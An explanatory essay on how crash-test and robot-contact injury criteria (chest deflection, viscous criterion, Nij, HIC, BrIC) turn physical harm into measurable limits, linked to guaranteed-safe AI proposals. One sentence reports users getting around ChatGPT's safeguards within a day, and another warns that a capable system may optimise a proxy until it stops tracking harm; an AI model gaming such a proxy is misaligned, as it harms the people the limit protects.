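# Biomechanical injury thresholds as a precedent for turning harm into measurable quantities

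## How a harm becomes a number that a machine can check

An injury threshold is the highest value of a measured quantity, such as the force on a person's chest or the acceleration of their head, that a safety rule allows. These thresholds come from impact biomechanics, the study of how blows and sudden stops damage the body. Car safety has motivated most of this research. Since the early 1970s, American regulators have judged cars partly by measurements from crash dummies, and since 2016 an international specification has set force and pressure limits for industrial robots that work within reach of people. Both systems use instrument readings to represent harms that a doctor could recognise.

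Some AI safety researchers also need to define harm mathematically, because they want to prove that an AI system will not hurt anyone. Very few harms have such a definition. Broken ribs and bruised arms more or less do, and engineers have worked with the resulting numbers for decades. This section explains how they got those numbers and what they gave up in the process.

### From a bruised chest to a speed limit

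Suppose a robot arm swings across a workbench and hits a person in the chest. The impact could cause a bruise, a cracked rib or, in a bad case, a torn lung. The arm's controller works with joint angles, speeds and motor torques, not injuries, so somebody has to work out how the risk of a cracked rib depends on the arm's speed.

Turning a harm into a number starts with the injury mechanism, the physical process by which a load damages tissue. A rib breaks when the chest wall caves in and bends it too far. According to King's *Fundamentals of Impact Biomechanics* (2000), researchers propose several mechanisms, test them, and keep the one that most consistently reproduces the injury. King was unsure whether any injury has only one mechanism. Diffuse damage to the brain's nerve fibres, for example, can result from a sudden rotation of the head or from a sudden stop in a straight line.

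If bending breaks the rib, then how far the chest is pushed in and the force pushing it both seem worth measuring. An injury criterion is a quantity of this kind, which engineers compute from measurements and which should rise with the risk of a given injury. Most criteria are simple, and King describes them as a short mathematical expression or just a level of force or acceleration.

The next step, and the expensive one, is to find out how much injury goes with how much compression. Toxicologists call this a dose-response relation, meaning a stable relation between the amount of an exposure and the frequency or severity of its effect. Injury researchers express it as an injury risk curve, which gives the probability of an injury of a stated severity at each value of the criterion.

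Researchers can't break volunteers' ribs to get such a curve, so they use surrogates, meaning whatever stands in for a living person in a test. Eppinger, Sun and colleagues (1999) described the faults of each kind in *Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint*, a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tests on volunteers have to stop short of injury, and most of the volunteers are soldiers. Cadavers can be tested until they are injured, but they have no muscle tension, their tissue has started to decay, and they vary in age and build. Live animals have working physiology, but researchers must translate their anatomy and injuries to human scale. Dummies and computer models depend on data from the other methods. Eppinger and colleagues concede that no one source is good enough, so researchers end up pooling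 the available data and applying judgement.

Eppinger and colleagues' chest data came from 71 frontal impact tests that researchers ran over five or six years, with cadavers in the driver's position and five combinations of belts, air bags and knee bolsters. Bands around the chest measured its deflection (how far it was pushed in), accelerometers measured its acceleration, and X-rays and autopsies showed the injuries. When Eppinger's team fitted statistical models to the results, peak chest acceleration and peak chest deflection each predicted injury to some degree, and combining them predicted it better than either alone. The team also acknowledged open questions about how to interpret the data.

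A risk curve does not show where safe ends and unsafe begins, so somebody has to choose a point on it, and the value at that point becomes the injury threshold, or limit. King lists the candidates, from what he calls the "Ouch" level for volunteers up to the level that kills half the subjects. He says car safety settled on a moderate to severe injury that should not threaten the life of the average occupant, because a stricter choice would make the car unaffordable. He warns that average tolerance values help a designer but do not apply to any individual, since bodies differ so much with age, sex, weight and chance biological differences.

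The last step is to check that the limit isn't exceeded. In a crash laboratory, an engineer simply compares the dummy's sensor readings with the limits. A worker at a bench has no sensor in their chest, so engineers have to convert the limit into something the robot can measure about itself. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) models the robot's arm and the worker's chest as two masses joined by a spring, which represents the soft tissue, and solves for the highest approach speed that keeps the force in the spring under the limit. The controller then only has to compare the robot's speed with that figure.

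The robot limits come from experiments on pain onset, the load at which a test subject first reports that pressure has become pain, rather than from an injury curve. *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications* (2024), from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), puts the load limit at the 75th percentile of the pain threshold. A robot that keeps to such a limit should stay well short of breaking a rib. But a pain threshold doesn't give the probability of a fracture, so robot engineers have less information than car engineers about how much safer one limit is than another.

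### The Abbreviated Injury Scale

A risk curve gives the probability of a specific outcome, and "injury" is too vague to serve as one. Car safety researchers mostly define the outcome using the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) maintains. According to AAAM's *AIS FAQ's*, the first version appeared in 1969 and the latest major revision in 2015. A coder looks up an injury in the AIS dictionary and records its type, location and severity. The severity levels are 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) and 6 (maximal). The coder records a 9 when there is too little information to grade the injury.

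The names of the grades vary slightly between sources. King calls grade 5 "life threatening", and Springer's reference entry *Abbreviated Injury Scale* calls grade 6 "unsurvivable". The label "unsurvivable" can mislead, because AAAM reserves grade 6 for a list of specific injuries. An injury that is not on the list does not become a grade 6 because the patient died of it.

AIS3+ means an injury of grade 3 or higher, so a curve for AIS3+ chest injury gives the probability of a chest injury that is at least serious. MAIS is the highest grade among a patient's injuries. AAAM's position statement *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)* records that the European Commission and its road safety group agreed in January 2013 on MAIS3+ as the common definition of a serious road injury.

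The same statement describes the scale as "consensus derived", meaning that physicians agreed on the grades rather than measuring them with an instrument. The grades are ranks, so a grade 4 injury is worse than a grade 2 injury but not necessarily twice as bad.

King defines AIS severity as threat to life and expressly excludes disability and impairment. AAAM's wording is slightly broader (an assessment of severity "including the threat to life"), but the emphasis is similar. King mentions elsewhere that minor rear-end collisions can cause long-term neck pain, which ranks low on a scale of threat to life even if it lasts for years. The choice of scale therefore causes the first loss of information about harm, before anyone takes a measurement. A car that does well on AIS3+ curves is good at keeping people alive, but the curves give much less information about who will still be in pain long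 afterwards.

### Two systems in daily use

The older system is the crash test. The purpose clause of the American rule for frontal crashes, NHTSA's *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2016), defines a crashworthy car by "forces and accelerations measured on anthropomorphic dummies in test crashes". A laboratory seats instrumented dummies in a car, crashes it, and compares the readings with the limits. Eppinger and colleagues report that the chest limits in 1999 were 60 g of acceleration (sixty times gravity) and 76 mm of deflection, both on a dummy the size of an average man. NHTSA's records of a side-impact pole test, which the Transportation Research Center in Ohio ran at 32.81 km/h in September 2020, list a peak rib deflection of 51.0 mm, a peak abdominal deflection of 30.6 mm and a Head Injury Criterion (a number computed from the head's acceleration) of 547 for the driver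 dummy. Producing these figures required no medical examination. King criticized government standards as hard to change once they exist, and considered many of them out of step with what researchers had since learned about injury.

The newer system covers robots. Traditional industrial robots work behind fences, but ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2016, describes four ways for people and robots to share a space. According to Zanella and colleagues, only one of the four, power and force limiting, deals with physical contact. It allows the robot to touch a person as long as force, pressure or energy stays under set limits. In February 2025, ISO (2025) published a new edition of its main standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2, which took over most of the specification's requirements. Zanella and colleagues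 report that the new edition includes the contact limits unchanged as Annex M.

In BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British printing of the new edition, Annex M is "informative", ISO's term for guidance, while the requirements for power and force limiting are in the main text. The whole standard covers only working adults in places closed to the public, and it excludes medical and household robots. It also drops the term "collaborative robot", because human-robot collaboration depends on the application and not on the robot alone. The same arm may be harmless with a sponge in its gripper and dangerous with a blade. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025), who led the work on ISO/TS 15066, expects Annex M to become a separate standard in due course.

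### What a proof of safety needs

The AI side of the story starts from dissatisfaction with testing. Developers probe a new model for dangerous behaviour and fix what they find, but failing to find a fault does not show that none is left. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated over several months and whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release. They want a quantitative guarantee instead, and they build it from three parts:

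- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world around it.
- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The idea has some recognition in AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas, citing Dalrymple and colleagues.

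The specification depends on the world model. Without a world model, a verifier can only prove things about the system's outputs, for instance that a controller never issues a certain command. Harm happens later, when the command has moved a robot arm and the arm has hit a person. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the specification written in the terms of the world model, and the model detailed enough to express it. If the model contains positions, masses and forces, "the force on the chest stays below this value" is a usable specification. "The worker does not get hurt" becomes usable only once somebody defines getting hurt in terms of forces, as an injury limit does.

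The robot case fits the scheme quite well. Two masses and a spring make a small world model, the force limit is the specification, and the formula that links force to speed is a verification short enough for an engineer to do on paper. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0 (none at all) to Level 7 (everything that humans might want, in all contexts). A contact limit would sit around Level 3, which they describe as hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly tractable to express formally.

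A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guarantee falls to about 37 percent over a thousand steps. This limit also applies to proofs that model a human chest as an ideal spring.

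The worked examples in the same paper show where injury limits would help and where they would not. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", without a variable to measure that harm. Contact limits could supply one for physical harm, although the existing limits assume working adults and a household may include a toddler. There is no force to measure for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about the edge cases. How to specify harm in general remains in dispute. One option is a proxy, something easier to define and measure that usually accompanies the harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can stop tracking the harm once a capable system starts optimising for it. Injury criteria are also proxies, and car makers have been designing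 to them since the 1970s, so there is a record of what happens when designers optimise for them.

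## Choosing a physical quantity that matches how tissue is injured

An injury criterion is a useful proxy only while it tracks the process that damages the tissue. For example, researchers revised their choice of quantity for chest injuries more than once. They first limited the acceleration of the whole torso, then how far the ribs move inwards, and some later argued that the speed of that movement should count too.

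### From acceleration to deflection

American rules limit chest acceleration to 60 g, except for spikes totaling no more than 3 milliseconds. General Motors' *The Viscous Criterion*, a 1989 promotional page in *Physics Today*, attributes the figure to military rocket sled experiments of the late 1950s. King credits the Air Force doctor John Paul Stapp with showing that the chest can withstand up to 45 g when a double shoulder harness holds the body.

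Acceleration is easy to measure. Because force equals mass times acceleration, an accelerometer on the spine shows roughly how hard a crash pushes on the whole torso. But as General Motors points out, this treats the body as a rigid structure. A harness and a steering wheel hub could stop a driver with the same acceleration, yet the harness spreads the load while the hub drives the breastbone inwards. Spinal acceleration doesn't measure how far the ribs have bent. This limitation was serious because, according to King, chest research began with the unbelted driver in a frontal crash.

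Force on the chest was one alternative. In early tests on embalmed cadavers, one body had four broken ribs at a peak force of 5.96 kilonewtons (kN), and the researchers saw extensive fractures at 8.23 kN. Kroell and colleagues then struck many cadavers in the chest with a rigid pendulum 152 mm across. King reports that the AIS grade of the injuries correlated more strongly with compression (r = 0.730) than with force (r = 0.524). Squaring these correlations suggests that compression accounts for roughly 53 percent of the variation in injury grade and force for 27 percent, but these are only rough estimates because AIS grades are ranks.

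Differences between bodies probably explain part of the gap. In the tests that King reviews, the stiffness of unembalmed chests under a slow load ranged from 6.3 to 10.9 kN per metre. At those values, a push of 200 newtons would compress the stiffest chest by 18 mm and the softest by 32 mm, so the same force bends some people's ribs much further than others'.

Neathery analysed Kroell's data and estimated that 76 mm of compression, a third of a mid-sized man's chest depth, would cause a grade 3 injury. The American deflection limit followed from that estimate. Even a small error in it matters, because King's table lists a grade 2 injury at 69 mm and a grade 4 injury at 92 mm.

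### Adding speed

Deflection is a better measure of injury for ribs than for the organs behind them. Soft tissue is viscoelastic, so its response to a load depends on how fast the load is applied. King describes how the mechanism of injury changes with speed. Below about 3 m/s, the rib cage injures the organs by crushing them, which takes compression of around 35 percent of the chest's depth. Between 5 and 30 m/s, compression combines with shear and stretching, and lung damage depends on the speed of the impact as well as the depth of compression. In an explosion, or when a baseball hits the chest, the speed of the pressure wave or the ball matters most.

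Ian Lau and David Viano, two scientists at General Motors, began studying how impact speed affects injury in 1981. They compressed rabbit livers by 16 percent, less than half the 35 percent that researchers treated as the tolerance level, at speeds from 5 to 20 m/s. The injuries got worse as the speed rose, even though all of these impacts would have counted as equally safe under a limit based only on maximum compression.

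Their answer was the viscous criterion (VC), which multiplies the speed of the chest wall by the compression at each moment and takes the highest value:

VC = max [ V(t) × C(t) ], where C(t) = D(t) / D₀

Here D(t) is the deflection at time t, D₀ is the original depth of the chest, and V(t) is the speed at which the deflection is changing. Compression is a ratio, so VC is in metres per second. The formula has a physical basis in a model of the chest with springs for the skeleton and dashpots for the soft tissue. A dashpot, like the damper on a door, resists more strongly the faster it moves. When General Motors' scientists calculated how much energy this model absorbs in an impact, the product of speed and compression was the dominant term.

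When the front wall of a chest 229 mm deep has moved in by 40 mm, the compression is about 0.17. If the wall is still moving at 3 m/s, VC, the product of speed and compression, is about 0.5 m/s; at 8 m/s, it is about 1.4 m/s. *The Viscous Criterion* (Lau and Viano, 1986) found that a peak VC of 1.0 m/s corresponds to a 25 percent chance of a severe chest injury (AIS4+) in a blunt frontal impact. The two VC values fall on opposite sides of 1.0 m/s, although the deflection is 40 mm in both cases. In a real impact, VC peaks before deflection does because the wall slows to a stop at its deepest point, where VC is zero.

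Further tests covered speeds from 5 to 22 m/s and compressions from 4 to 55 percent. According to General Motors, VC was the only measure that defined the risk adequately over the whole range, including 4 percent compression at 22 m/s and 55 percent at 5 m/s. The company was also using the research to promote a new steering wheel, which is a reason to treat its account with some caution. But King also considered VC a statistically better predictor of chest injury than the existing limits, though he thought those limits appeared to work well. Lau and Viano meant VC to supplement the compression limit, which still covers slow crushing.

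NHTSA's researchers reached a different result. Kuppa and Eppinger, in *Development of an Improved Thoracic Injury Criterion*, measured deflection at five points on the chest and added the largest value to the acceleration of the spine. This sum predicted injury significantly better than VC did. NHTSA proposed a limit on a sum of this kind, the Combined Thoracic Index (CTI), which Eppinger and colleagues define as follows:

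CTI = A_max / A_int + D_max / D_int

The numerators are the measured peaks of acceleration and deflection, and the denominators are a critical value for each. The two groups may disagree less than it seems, because the General Motors experiments included very fast blows, whereas the 71 cadaver tests used to develop the CTI involved ordinary car restraints. General Motors itself recommended compression for judging the risk to belted occupants.

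NHTSA adopted neither VC nor the CTI. Some commenters feared that the stricter CTI would lead to more aggressive air bags or softer car structures, and the American car makers' association questioned several data points. *Supplement* (Eppinger, Sun and colleagues, 2000) explains that the agency kept separate limits for the mid-sized male dummy, at 60 g and a slightly lower deflection of 63 mm. The agency's preliminary research suggested that a limit on deflection rate might be redundant. Such a limit would also have been hard to apply, because standard crash tests had no sensor that measured the speed of the chest wall directly. Engineers had to calculate it from deflection or acceleration readings, and noise affected the result.

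If noise adds an error of 0.5 mm between two deflection readings taken 0.1 milliseconds apart, the calculated speed is wrong by 5 m/s, as much as the difference between the two chests in the example. Filtering reduces the error, but engineers then have to agree on a method. *An Evaluation of Various Viscous Criterion Computational Algorithms* (1993) compared methods from Wayne State University, NHTSA and Ford. These problems can make a quantity a poor basis for a legal limit even when it follows the injury mechanism well.

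### Two loads on the neck, one on the thigh

A criterion for neck injury needs to combine loads. If a driver sits too close to an inflating air bag, part of the bag can get under the chin, pull the head away from the neck and bend the neck backwards. The tension stretches the whole neck, and the bending stretches the front further. The two loads together may therefore injure a neck that could withstand either one alone.

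Older American rules set a separate limit for each load. UBC Wiki's *Injury Criteria* credits Prasad and Daniel's 1984 experiments on pigs with showing that engineers should add tension and backward bending together. NHTSA extended the idea to all four combinations of tension or compression with forward or backward bending, and called the result Nij, where i and j stand for the two kinds of load:

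Nij = F_z / F_int + M_y / M_int

F_z is the force along the neck, and M_y is the moment bending it at the base of the skull. F_int and M_int are their critical values, and a car fails if F_z/F_int + M_y/M_int exceeds 1.0. For a normally seated mid-sized male dummy, Eppinger and colleagues give critical values of 6,806 newtons for tension and 135 newton-metres for backward bending. A tension of 3,000 newtons gives a ratio of 0.44, and a backward bending moment of 90 newton-metres gives 0.67. Although both loads are well below their critical values, the ratios add up to 1.11, so the car fails.

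On its own, this formula allows up to 6,806 newtons of tension when there is no bending. Car makers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the National Transportation Safety Board all thought this was too high, and NHTSA added a separate tension limit of 4,170 newtons. Car makers also argued that people who see a crash coming tense their neck muscles, which then carry some of the load. NHTSA accepted slightly higher limits for this reason, but acknowledged that no biomechanical data showed how large the effect was.

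The thigh is a simpler case. In a frontal crash the dashboard pushes on the knee and the load travels along the thigh bone (the femur) towards the pelvis, so the force along the bone is enough to describe it. Eppinger and colleagues rely on an analysis of 126 knee impacts by Morgan and colleagues, who found that force in the femur predicted injury to the kneecap, femur and pelvis very well. They put the probability of a fracture at 35 percent for a force of 10 kN, which is NHTSA's limit for the mid-sized male dummy. Car makers proposed 9.07 kN without explaining the figure, and NHTSA kept its own limit, partly to give designers more freedom to protect the head, neck and chest. The criterion works because the direction of the load is known in advance. A blow to the side of the thigh could bend and break the femur with very little force along it.

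### Force, pressure, energy and strain

Strain is how much a piece of tissue deforms relative to its size. It is probably the closest of the four quantities to what happens when tissue tears, but it is also the hardest to measure. Eppinger and Shaibani explain in *Examination of the Theoretical Bases of Current Injury Indices* that sensors inside a body cause damage that an examiner can't distinguish from damage from the impact. Researchers therefore mostly measure at the surface and infer what happened inside.

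Eppinger and Shaibani tested how well three surface measures track internal stress, strain and energy, using 30 runs of a simple computer model of a side impact. The model represented the body as a row of six masses joined by springs and dampers, with a seventh mass for the object that hits it. Deflection best predicted the highest local strain. The Thoracic Trauma Index, which uses peak accelerations of the rib and spine, followed the viscous part of the stress almost perfectly. VC best predicted the total energy absorbed. None of the three predicted everything, so the right choice depends on which internal quantity causes the injury. The model is far simpler than a human chest, and Eppinger had also helped to propose the Thoracic Trauma Index, so the result isn't enough to decide which criterion is best for people.

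For skin and other soft tissue, the choice is usually between force, pressure and energy. Force measures the total push. Pressure is force divided by contact area, so it shows how concentrated the push is. Energy is force multiplied by the distance over which it acts.

Suppose a needle and a foam ball each push on the skin with an average force of 10 newtons over 10 mm, so that each delivers 0.1 joules. The pressure is 2,000 newtons per square centimetre under a needle tip with an area of 0.5 square millimetres, but only 0.5 newtons per square centimetre under a ball that touches 20 square centimetres of skin. The needle puts its energy into a tiny volume of tissue, where the strain is large enough to pierce the skin. The ball spreads its energy over a large volume, and the foam absorbs some of it by deforming, so no part of the skin stretches very far.

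Zanella and colleagues use the same needle and ball to explain why energy is a poor guide to pain. They put the needle's pressure above 1,000 newtons per square centimetre and the ball's below 50, but give no source for either figure. The needle causes a sharp pain and the ball a dull one or none, because nerve endings react to how steeply and how fast the tissue deforms.

Energy is still a useful measure. Zanella and colleagues cite skull experiments in which the energy needed to cause a fracture varied less with loading speed than peak force did. An energy limit also requires less information about the exact shape and softness of the contact. But most available thresholds come from cadavers, dummies and reconstructed accidents and concern serious damage such as fractures, so they give little guidance about the point at which a living person bruises.

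### Where a criterion stops working

A well-chosen quantity can still mislead if the sensor is in the wrong place. Crash dummies have typically measured deflection at the breastbone, which makes sense when a steering wheel hits the middle of the chest, but a diagonal belt loads the chest unevenly. In studies that King reviews, all the belt fractures were in the breastbone or in the lower ribs on the side nearer the middle of the car. A gauge in the middle of the chest could miss the place where the ribs bend most. *Thoracic Trauma Assessment Formulations for Restrained Drivers in Simulated Frontal Impacts* (Morgan, Eppinger and colleagues, 1994) addressed this by using the pattern of deformation to decide whether a restraint was acting like a belt or an air bag, then applying a separate criterion to each. This two-step method predicted injuries better in the paper's data. NHTSA also evaluated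 a dummy chest that measured displacement at four internal points.

A peak value can mislead when loads arrive at different rates. Stapp's sled tests were an early sign of this. According to King, a well-restrained chest could take 45 g, but 30 g was intolerable when the acceleration built up at 1,000 g per second. A limit based only on the peak would have wrongly rated the 45 g case as more dangerous. Adding speed to the criterion doesn't fully solve the problem, because tissues differ in their sensitivity to speed. In a later experiment by Lau and Viano on 123 anaesthetised rabbits, the air sacs of the lung were more sensitive to speed than the regions where blood vessels join.

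Criteria also become unreliable outside the conditions in which researchers tested them. Ridella and Viano analysed six data sets in *Determining Tolerance to Compression and Viscous Injury in Frontal and Lateral Impacts* and found in each a speed that best separated crushing injuries from viscous ones. VC correlated less well with injury as they added tests below that speed. In Eppinger and Shaibani's model, an impact with a wall produced a higher VC than an impact with a pendulum for the same peak stress inside the body. A VC limit based on pendulum tests could therefore be wrong for a car door that hits a passenger like a moving wall.

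The measure also has to match the severity of the injury and the direction of the load. UBC Wiki notes that NHTSA developed Nij for serious neck injuries (AIS3+), yet researchers widely use it to estimate the risk of whiplash, a grade 1 injury. Nij also ignores sideways bending, which matters more in a side impact than in a frontal crash. When DaimlerChrysler asked NHTSA to drop the bending term and limit tension alone, the agency agreed that tension was the best predictor in the available tests of people sitting too close to an air bag. But it kept the bending term because those tests had mainly covered tension with backward bending, and future cars might load the neck in other ways.

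## The Head Injury Criterion and the brain injuries it misses

American crash tests measure the danger to an occupant's head mainly by one number, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which engineers compute from the head's acceleration in a straight line. Much of the original data came from skull fractures. HIC does not account for rotation, although many researchers think sudden rotation causes the worst diffuse damage to the brain. NHTSA's researchers later developed a second criterion to cover rotation, but they had to rely on animals and computer models.

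### The Wayne State curve

In 1954 the Ford Motor Company commissioned Wayne State University in Detroit to find out how hard a forehead can hit a steel block. *Final Report of Workshop on Criteria for Head Injury and Helmet Standards* (Fenner, Thomas and colleagues, 2005) describes how researchers dropped isolated cadaver heads and whole embalmed bodies. The whole-body tests consisted of 23 drops with four cadavers, aged 63 to 76, at 18 to 24 km/h.

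A cadaver can't lose consciousness, so these tests could produce a fracture but not a concussion. Deriving a brain injury limit from them requires assuming that a blow almost hard enough to crack the skull is also almost hard enough to injure the brain. Figures that the neurosurgeon Thomas Gennarelli presented at the workshop suggest that the two injuries are weakly linked. Only 29 percent of vehicle occupants with a concussion had a skull fracture, as did 30 percent of those with the most severe diffuse injury. He also pointed out that a skull can break without injury to the brain.

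The Wayne State Tolerance Curve shows how much acceleration a head can withstand for a given length of time. The cadaver drops covered only short blows. King explains that the full curve also drew on concussions in animals and on sled rides by human volunteers, which lasted much longer. According to UBC Wiki's *Documentation:FIB book/brain neck injury criteria*, the researchers drew the curve by hand.

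King says that the curve was based on very few data points and that the instruments were questionable. He adds that Ono and colleagues later confirmed the curve in experiments on monkeys and other primates. Its general shape, which shows that a head can take a higher acceleration if the blow is shorter, is therefore fairly credible, but its exact height for a living person is much less certain.

### Gadd's index and Versace's correction

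Charles Gadd of General Motors turned the curve into a formula in 1966. On logarithmic scales, the curve is close to a straight line with a slope of −2.5, so a^2.5 × T is roughly the same at every point on it, where a is the acceleration and T is the longest tolerable duration. Gadd chose 1,000 as the limit, with a in g and T in seconds, because it matched some of the Wayne State data. By this rule, a head can take a steady 100 g for 10 milliseconds, since 100^2.5 is 100,000 and a hundredth of that is 1,000. If the blow lasts 40 milliseconds, the tolerable acceleration falls to about 57 g.

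In a real blow the acceleration rises and falls. Gadd raised it to the power of 2.5 at each moment and added up the results over the whole blow, which gives the Gadd Severity Index (GSI):

GSI = ∫ a(t)^2.5 dt

John Versace of Ford reviewed the index in 1971. He thought the biomechanical data were too poor to determine the exponent accurately, and he wanted a formula that worked better for long, gentle decelerations and for blows with more than one peak. His version kept the exponent of 2.5 but applied it to the average acceleration.

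The choice of formula can decide whether a car passes. Suppose the head's acceleration climbs steadily to 160 g and falls steadily back to zero within 15 milliseconds, averaging 80 g. Gadd's index comes to about 1,390, because the exponent gives the peak extra weight. Versace's formula, which uses the average acceleration over the whole blow, gives about 860. With a limit of 1,000, the car fails on Gadd's formula and passes on Versace's. The Wayne State data were too sparse to settle which is right.

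American regulators added one more step in the early 1970s to produce HIC. James Newman, an engineer who has criticised the criterion since 1975, complained at the 2005 workshop that NHTSA introduced it without peer review.

### What HIC computes

HIC applies Versace's average to whichever part of the blow gives the worst result:

HIC = max over t₁ and t₂ of { (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 }

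Here a(t) is the resultant acceleration, in g, of the head's centre of gravity at time t. The resultant is the overall size of the acceleration, combining its forward, sideways and vertical parts. The times t₁ and t₂, in seconds, mark the start and end of a window, and the expression in square brackets is the average acceleration over that window. A computer tries every possible window and keeps the highest result.

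The simplest case is a steady 80 g for 15 milliseconds. The result is highest when the window exactly fits the pulse. The average is then 80 g, 80^2.5 is about 57,200, and multiplying by 0.015 seconds gives a HIC of about 859. A 10-millisecond window within the pulse has the same average, but multiplying by the shorter time gives only 572. A 20-millisecond window includes 5 milliseconds of no acceleration, which lowers the average to 60 g and the result to 558.

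For the blow that peaks at 160 g, the worst window is the middle 8.6 milliseconds, where the average acceleration is about 114 g and HIC comes to about 1,200. The blow as a whole scores 860 and would pass a limit of 1,000, but its middle fails. Newman objected that under HIC a "safe" pulse can contain an "unsafe" one. The objection isn't decisive, because a violent spike may well do harm even if a gentler push surrounds it. But no experiment established that the brain responds only to the worst window.

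Average acceleration multiplied by time is the change in speed, so HIC over a given window is proportional to the change in speed to the power of 2.5, divided by the window's duration to the power of 1.5. If a head loses the same speed in half the time, its HIC rises by a factor of about 2.8. Padding and air bags are so effective at lowering HIC because they spread the stop over a longer time.

Early versions of the HIC did not limit the length of the window, so a long, gentle stop could produce a high score. A steady 40 g for 100 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 1,010. In 1986 NHTSA proposed limiting the window to 36 milliseconds (HIC36), which cuts the score for the same stop to 364. A 15-millisecond window (HIC15) cuts it to 152. The two versions give the same score for a blow shorter than 15 milliseconds. The American frontal crash rule has used HIC15 since 2000, with a limit of 700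 instead of 1,000 for the dummy representing an average man. The rules for side impacts and interior padding still used HIC36 when the workshop met in 2005.

HIC has no term for rotation. If a head spins about its own centre of gravity, the linear acceleration at that point is zero, so HIC is zero however fast the head spins. In practice, heads swing on necks, so rotation usually comes with some linear acceleration. Newman acknowledged a strong correlation between the two in experiments. Andrew Mellor of the FIA, the governing body of motor racing, studied 17 racing crashes and found that HIC was nearly always proportional to both. If rotation and linear acceleration always rose together, it wouldn't matter much that HIC measures only one of them.

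### Holbourn's argument for rotation

The case for measuring rotation separately is older than HIC. In *A Modern Perspective on Historical Brain Injury Research*, Takhounts traces it to a 1943 paper by the physicist A.H.S. Holbourn. Takhounts has a stake in the argument because he works at NHTSA and led the development of its rotational criterion, but the physics is easy to follow.

Holbourn started from the physical properties of the skull and its contents. Brain tissue, blood and the fluid around the brain all have about the density of water. The brain hardly compresses, but it changes shape very easily, like jelly, while the skull is far stiffer. He also assumed that brain tissue is injured when its particles are pulled apart and don't rejoin, and that the amount of pulling is proportional to shear strain, which is how far neighbouring layers slide past each other.

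If you push a rigid box completely full of jelly in a straight line, the pressure rises at one end and falls at the other, but the jelly keeps its shape because it has no room to move. If you twist the box, the walls drag the outer layers round while the middle lags behind, and the layers shear. Holbourn concluded that linear acceleration produces only small shear strains in the brain, mainly near openings in the skull and the fluid-filled cavities, and that rotation produces much larger ones. He checked the pattern with a gelatin brain in a paraffin wax skull, using polarised light to show where the gelatin was strained.

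Earlier experiments gave him some support. In 1941 Denny-Brown and Russell struck cats, dogs and monkeys with a pendulum and found that the head had to be free to move for a concussion to occur. A 1936 experiment by Grundfest suggested that pressure alone does little to a nerve fibre. He put a frog's nerve under 5,000 pounds per square inch, about 340 times atmospheric pressure. The nerve's signal weakened by only 10 percent and recovered at once when he released the pressure.

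King is less willing to dismiss linear acceleration. He lists pressure among the mechanisms of brain injury, because high pressure can bruise the brain under the blow, and low pressure on the far side can tear tissue or form vapour bubbles that do damage when they collapse. He also thinks pressure differences across the brain can cause shear. But he agrees that the brain moves more inside the skull when the head has a large angular acceleration. Rotation can also stretch and break the bridging veins, which drain blood from the brain. King describes a computer model in which this happens when a quarterback falls backwards and hits the back of his head.

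Holbourn also distinguished between long and short blows, which later affected the choice of criterion. In a long blow, the strain in the brain is proportional to the head's acceleration. In a very short blow, the brain has no time to respond while the force acts, and the strain depends on the total change in velocity. A criterion for long blows should therefore use angular acceleration, and one for short blows should use angular velocity.

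Experiments on primates showed that the direction of rotation also matters a great deal. In a series Gennarelli reported in 1987, 28 animals received comparable accelerations in one of three directions. He graded their diffuse axonal injury (widespread damage to the brain's nerve fibres) from 0 to 3. All nine animals whose heads nodded had grade 0 or 1. Nine of the ten whose heads turned from side to side had grade 2. Eight of the nine whose heads tilted towards the shoulder had grade 3. No single limit on the size of a rotation could be correct for all three groups, and HIC ignores both rotation and its direction.

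### How NHTSA's researchers derived BrIC

To write a criterion for rotation, researchers needed to know how fast a human head can turn before the brain is injured, but they could not injure people to find out. Ommaya made an early estimate in 1985 by scaling results from monkeys and chimpanzees by brain mass. He put the onset of concussion in people at 20 to 30 radians per second, or roughly three to five turns per second. He considered his figures reliable for rhesus monkeys, sketchy for chimpanzees and "completely speculative for man".

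Takhounts, Craig and colleagues (2013), in *Development of Brain Injury Criteria (BrIC)*, used a computer model of the human brain to relate animal injuries to human ones. They began with 67 earlier experiments on rhesus monkeys, baboons and miniature pigs, in which researchers had recorded both the head's motion and the resulting injury. They treated the severe cases, such as animals that stayed unconscious for more than 15 minutes, as equivalent to AIS4+ brain injuries in humans.

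The researchers then scaled each motion to the size of a human head. Their rule keeps linear speeds the same, divides angular velocity by the ratio of human to monkey head size, and multiplies time by the same ratio. If a human head is twice the size of a monkey's, then 200 radians per second over 5 milliseconds in the monkey becomes 100 radians per second over 10 milliseconds in the person. The surface of the head moves at the same speed in both cases, because the human head's surface is twice as far from the centre and the head turns half as fast.

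The team fed these scaled motions into two finite-element models, which divide the head into many small blocks and calculate how each one deforms. NHTSA's own model, SIMon, has about 46,000 elements, and the second, from an industry consortium, has about 271,000. Two measures summarised the result:

- The *cumulative strain damage measure* (CSDM) is the fraction of the brain's volume that at some moment stretches by more than 25 percent.
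- The *maximum principal strain* (MPS) is the largest stretch anywhere in the brain.

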